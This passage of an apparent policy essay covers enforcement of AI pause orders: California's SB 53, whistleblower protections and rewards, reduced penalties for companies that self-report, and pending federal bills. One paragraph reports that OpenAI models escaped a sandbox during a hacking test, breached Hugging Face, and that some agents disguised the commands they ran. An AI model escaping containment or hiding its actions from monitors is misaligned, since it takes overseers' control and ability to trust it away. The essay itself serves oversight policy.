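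OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a high-risk model could also work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified this in the model's safety report. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests, which its internal experts had confirmed. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said he didn't find the original wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier OpenAI model had already scored higher than any other model on tests of autonomous work.

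California's Attorney General wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed by December 2026.

OpenAI's reading of its framework may well have been sincere, but that is only a partial defence. SB 53 excuses a false statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but has no similar exception for a company that fails to follow its framework. Still, an official trying to prove a breach would have to argue over a rule that OpenAI wrote, using tests that OpenAI chose. A company could avoid that argument next time by making its framework vaguer. A pause order would be easier to enforce if the regulator wrote the definitions.

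According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published in July, SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach because nobody was killed or injured, there was no catastrophic damage, and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

The first two reasons are sound, but the third is more doubtful. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies to tests "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The outside investigators later found that some of its agents had disguised the commands they ran, which looks a lot like deceiving the developer. It is harder to say whether this showed a materially increased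 catastrophic risk, and no court appears to have decided the question.

OpenAI may have told officials about the breach anyway. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about it. A report to California would have been confidential, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The state's emergency office must publish anonymous totals each year from January 2027, so the public may learn how many companies reported incidents but not which ones.

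State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that it was a strong law but that his work wasn't finished. Before passing the bill, lawmakers narrowed some categories of incident to cover only those that cause harm. New York and Illinois have copied the resulting definition, so companies there could make the same argument about the next breach. New York's regulator, though, can add reporting requirements without a new law.

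### What would make an employee report

A company can keep a violation out of its reports, but it can't be sure that every employee will keep quiet. In the earlier example, 50 people who each had a 2% chance of reporting gave a 64% chance of at least one report. With the European fine, that would be just enough to deter a violation if every report led to proof. With a $1 million fine, each of the 50 would need about a 15% chance of reporting. The real chance of being caught is probably lower, since colleagues influence one another and a report isn't proof.

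SB 53 gives fairly strong protection to a small group it calls "covered employees". A company may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and tell their directors about those reports every quarter.

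However, SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would often exclude the engineers most likely to know about a secret training run. California's general whistleblower law would still protect those engineers if they reported lawbreaking, which would probably include a breach of a federal pause order, but they would have less protection for reporting something dangerous but legal. Lawmakers also removed contractors from SB 53's protections, although contractors often build data centres and prepare training data. SB 53 doesn't cover disclosures to journalists either, so it wouldn't have protected the people who told Reuters about the German wiki.

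Illinois has adopted much the same protections but not California's rule on the burden of proof. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, though New York's general labour law offers some protection. In the EU, a general whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act and covers contractors as well as employees. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect AI workers throughout the United States, but Congress doesn't appear to have passed it.

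Whistleblower protection only limits what an employee loses by reporting. An employee whose savings are in company shares could still lose a great deal if a report leads to a longer pause. Rewards could offset some of that loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. Its largest award, in 2023, was nearly $279 million.

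The same percentages would produce very different rewards under the AI laws. A $1.8 billion fine would yield a reward of between $180 million and $540 million. A $1 million fine would yield at most $300,000, or nothing if the SEC's rule that sanctions must exceed $1 million also applied. A reward scheme for pause violations would therefore need large fines or another source of money.

If a reward raised each person's chance of reporting from 2% to 5%, the chance of at least one report among 50 people would rise from 64% to 92%. In a group of ten, it would rise from 18% to 40%. But large rewards also attract weak or false tips, and an employee might let a violation grow, hoping for a bigger fine. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay. This would be especially important in a pause, when a late report is much less useful.

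Some employees may already be able to use the SEC's whistleblower scheme, because a company that sells shares while hiding from investors that it has broken a pause order may be committing securities fraud. But the SEC would investigate what the company told investors, and the regulator running the pause might not hear about the breach for months.

### Lower penalties for companies that confess

A regulator could also offer companies a lower penalty for reporting their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that this need not weaken deterrence, as long as the penalty for confessing is equal to, or just below, the penalty a violator would expect on average if it kept quiet.

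Suppose a company discovers that one of its models broke the terms of a pause by accident. The fine is $1.8 billion and the regulator has a 40% chance of finding out, so silence would cost the company $720 million on average. If the penalty for confessing is $700 million, confessing is cheaper. The company still has almost as much reason to prevent such accidents, because each one costs it about the same. The regulator learns of the violation sooner and saves the cost of finding it.

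The offer works much less well for deliberate cheating. Suppose the company broke the rules on purpose for a $3 billion gain, which it would lose by confessing. Silence would cost it 40% of $4.8 billion, or $1.92 billion, on average. Confessing would cost it $3 billion even if the regulator waived the whole fine, so it would stay silent.

An employee's threat to report could change this. If it raised the chance of exposure to 80%, silence would cost $3.84 billion on average, and the company would do better to confess as long as the remaining fine was under $840 million. Protecting whistleblowers and rewarding confession therefore work better together than alone.

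None of the three state laws sets a lower penalty for a company that reports its own breach. Such a discount would have suited many of the failures of 2026, when companies were slow to report things that had brought them no obvious profit. It wouldn't have helped with the Medicare breach while OpenAI was unaware of it. The regulator would also need to require monitoring, or a company could avoid both the fine and the duty to report by choosing not to look for breaches.

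### Pending bills and the White House Accord

Reports help a regulator run a pause only if it has the power to act on them. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) finds that Congress has created no general power to halt an AI system, and that the state laws require companies to report and assess risks but don't let officials stop anything. The executive order of June 2026 states that it does not authorise compulsory approval of new models. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI, and none fully explained when operation could resume.

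Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed compulsory testing in the Great American AI Act. Government-licensed private organisations would test the most powerful models against a standard set by the government's AI testing center. They would monitor the risks continuously and report to the center at least twice a year. If they found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

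Gillian Hadfield, who supports the bill, calls this "an independent crash test" in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026) and contrasts it with existing laws that leave companies to assess themselves. She helped develop the model of private verification that the bill uses, so she isn't a neutral judge of it. The bill would let the government check a developer's claims about how dangerous a model is, but its court remedy would block only the model's release, not its training or internal use. Reports every six months would also be too infrequent for a pause unless testers had to report serious findings immediately.

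Other proposals deal with halt powers. Perez mentions an AI Kill Switch Act introduced in July 2026. Mandiner, a Hungarian news site, describes what may be the same bill, by Representative Ted Lieu. Under it, companies would report incidents to the government and establish formal procedures for responding to them, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. Officials could then check that a company had a shutdown plan and, if they required drills, that the plan worked. They would need other evidence to tell whether the company had shut down every copy of a model.

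None of these bills appears to have become law by December 2026, and none would give the regulator a full account of a company's chips and research.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact of September 2026, is already in effect. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board safety committee. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. An outside auditor could learn a lot about a company, as METR may at Anthropic. But the Accord doesn't appear to give officials any right to the auditor's evidence, so by itself it would let the government verify very little.

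If officials ask a company whether an auditor has found any forbidden training and it knowingly gives a false answer, it may be breaking the false-statements law and could be prosecuted, even though it joined the Accord voluntarily. But it could decline to reply unless it had a legal duty to answer, such as a subpoena.
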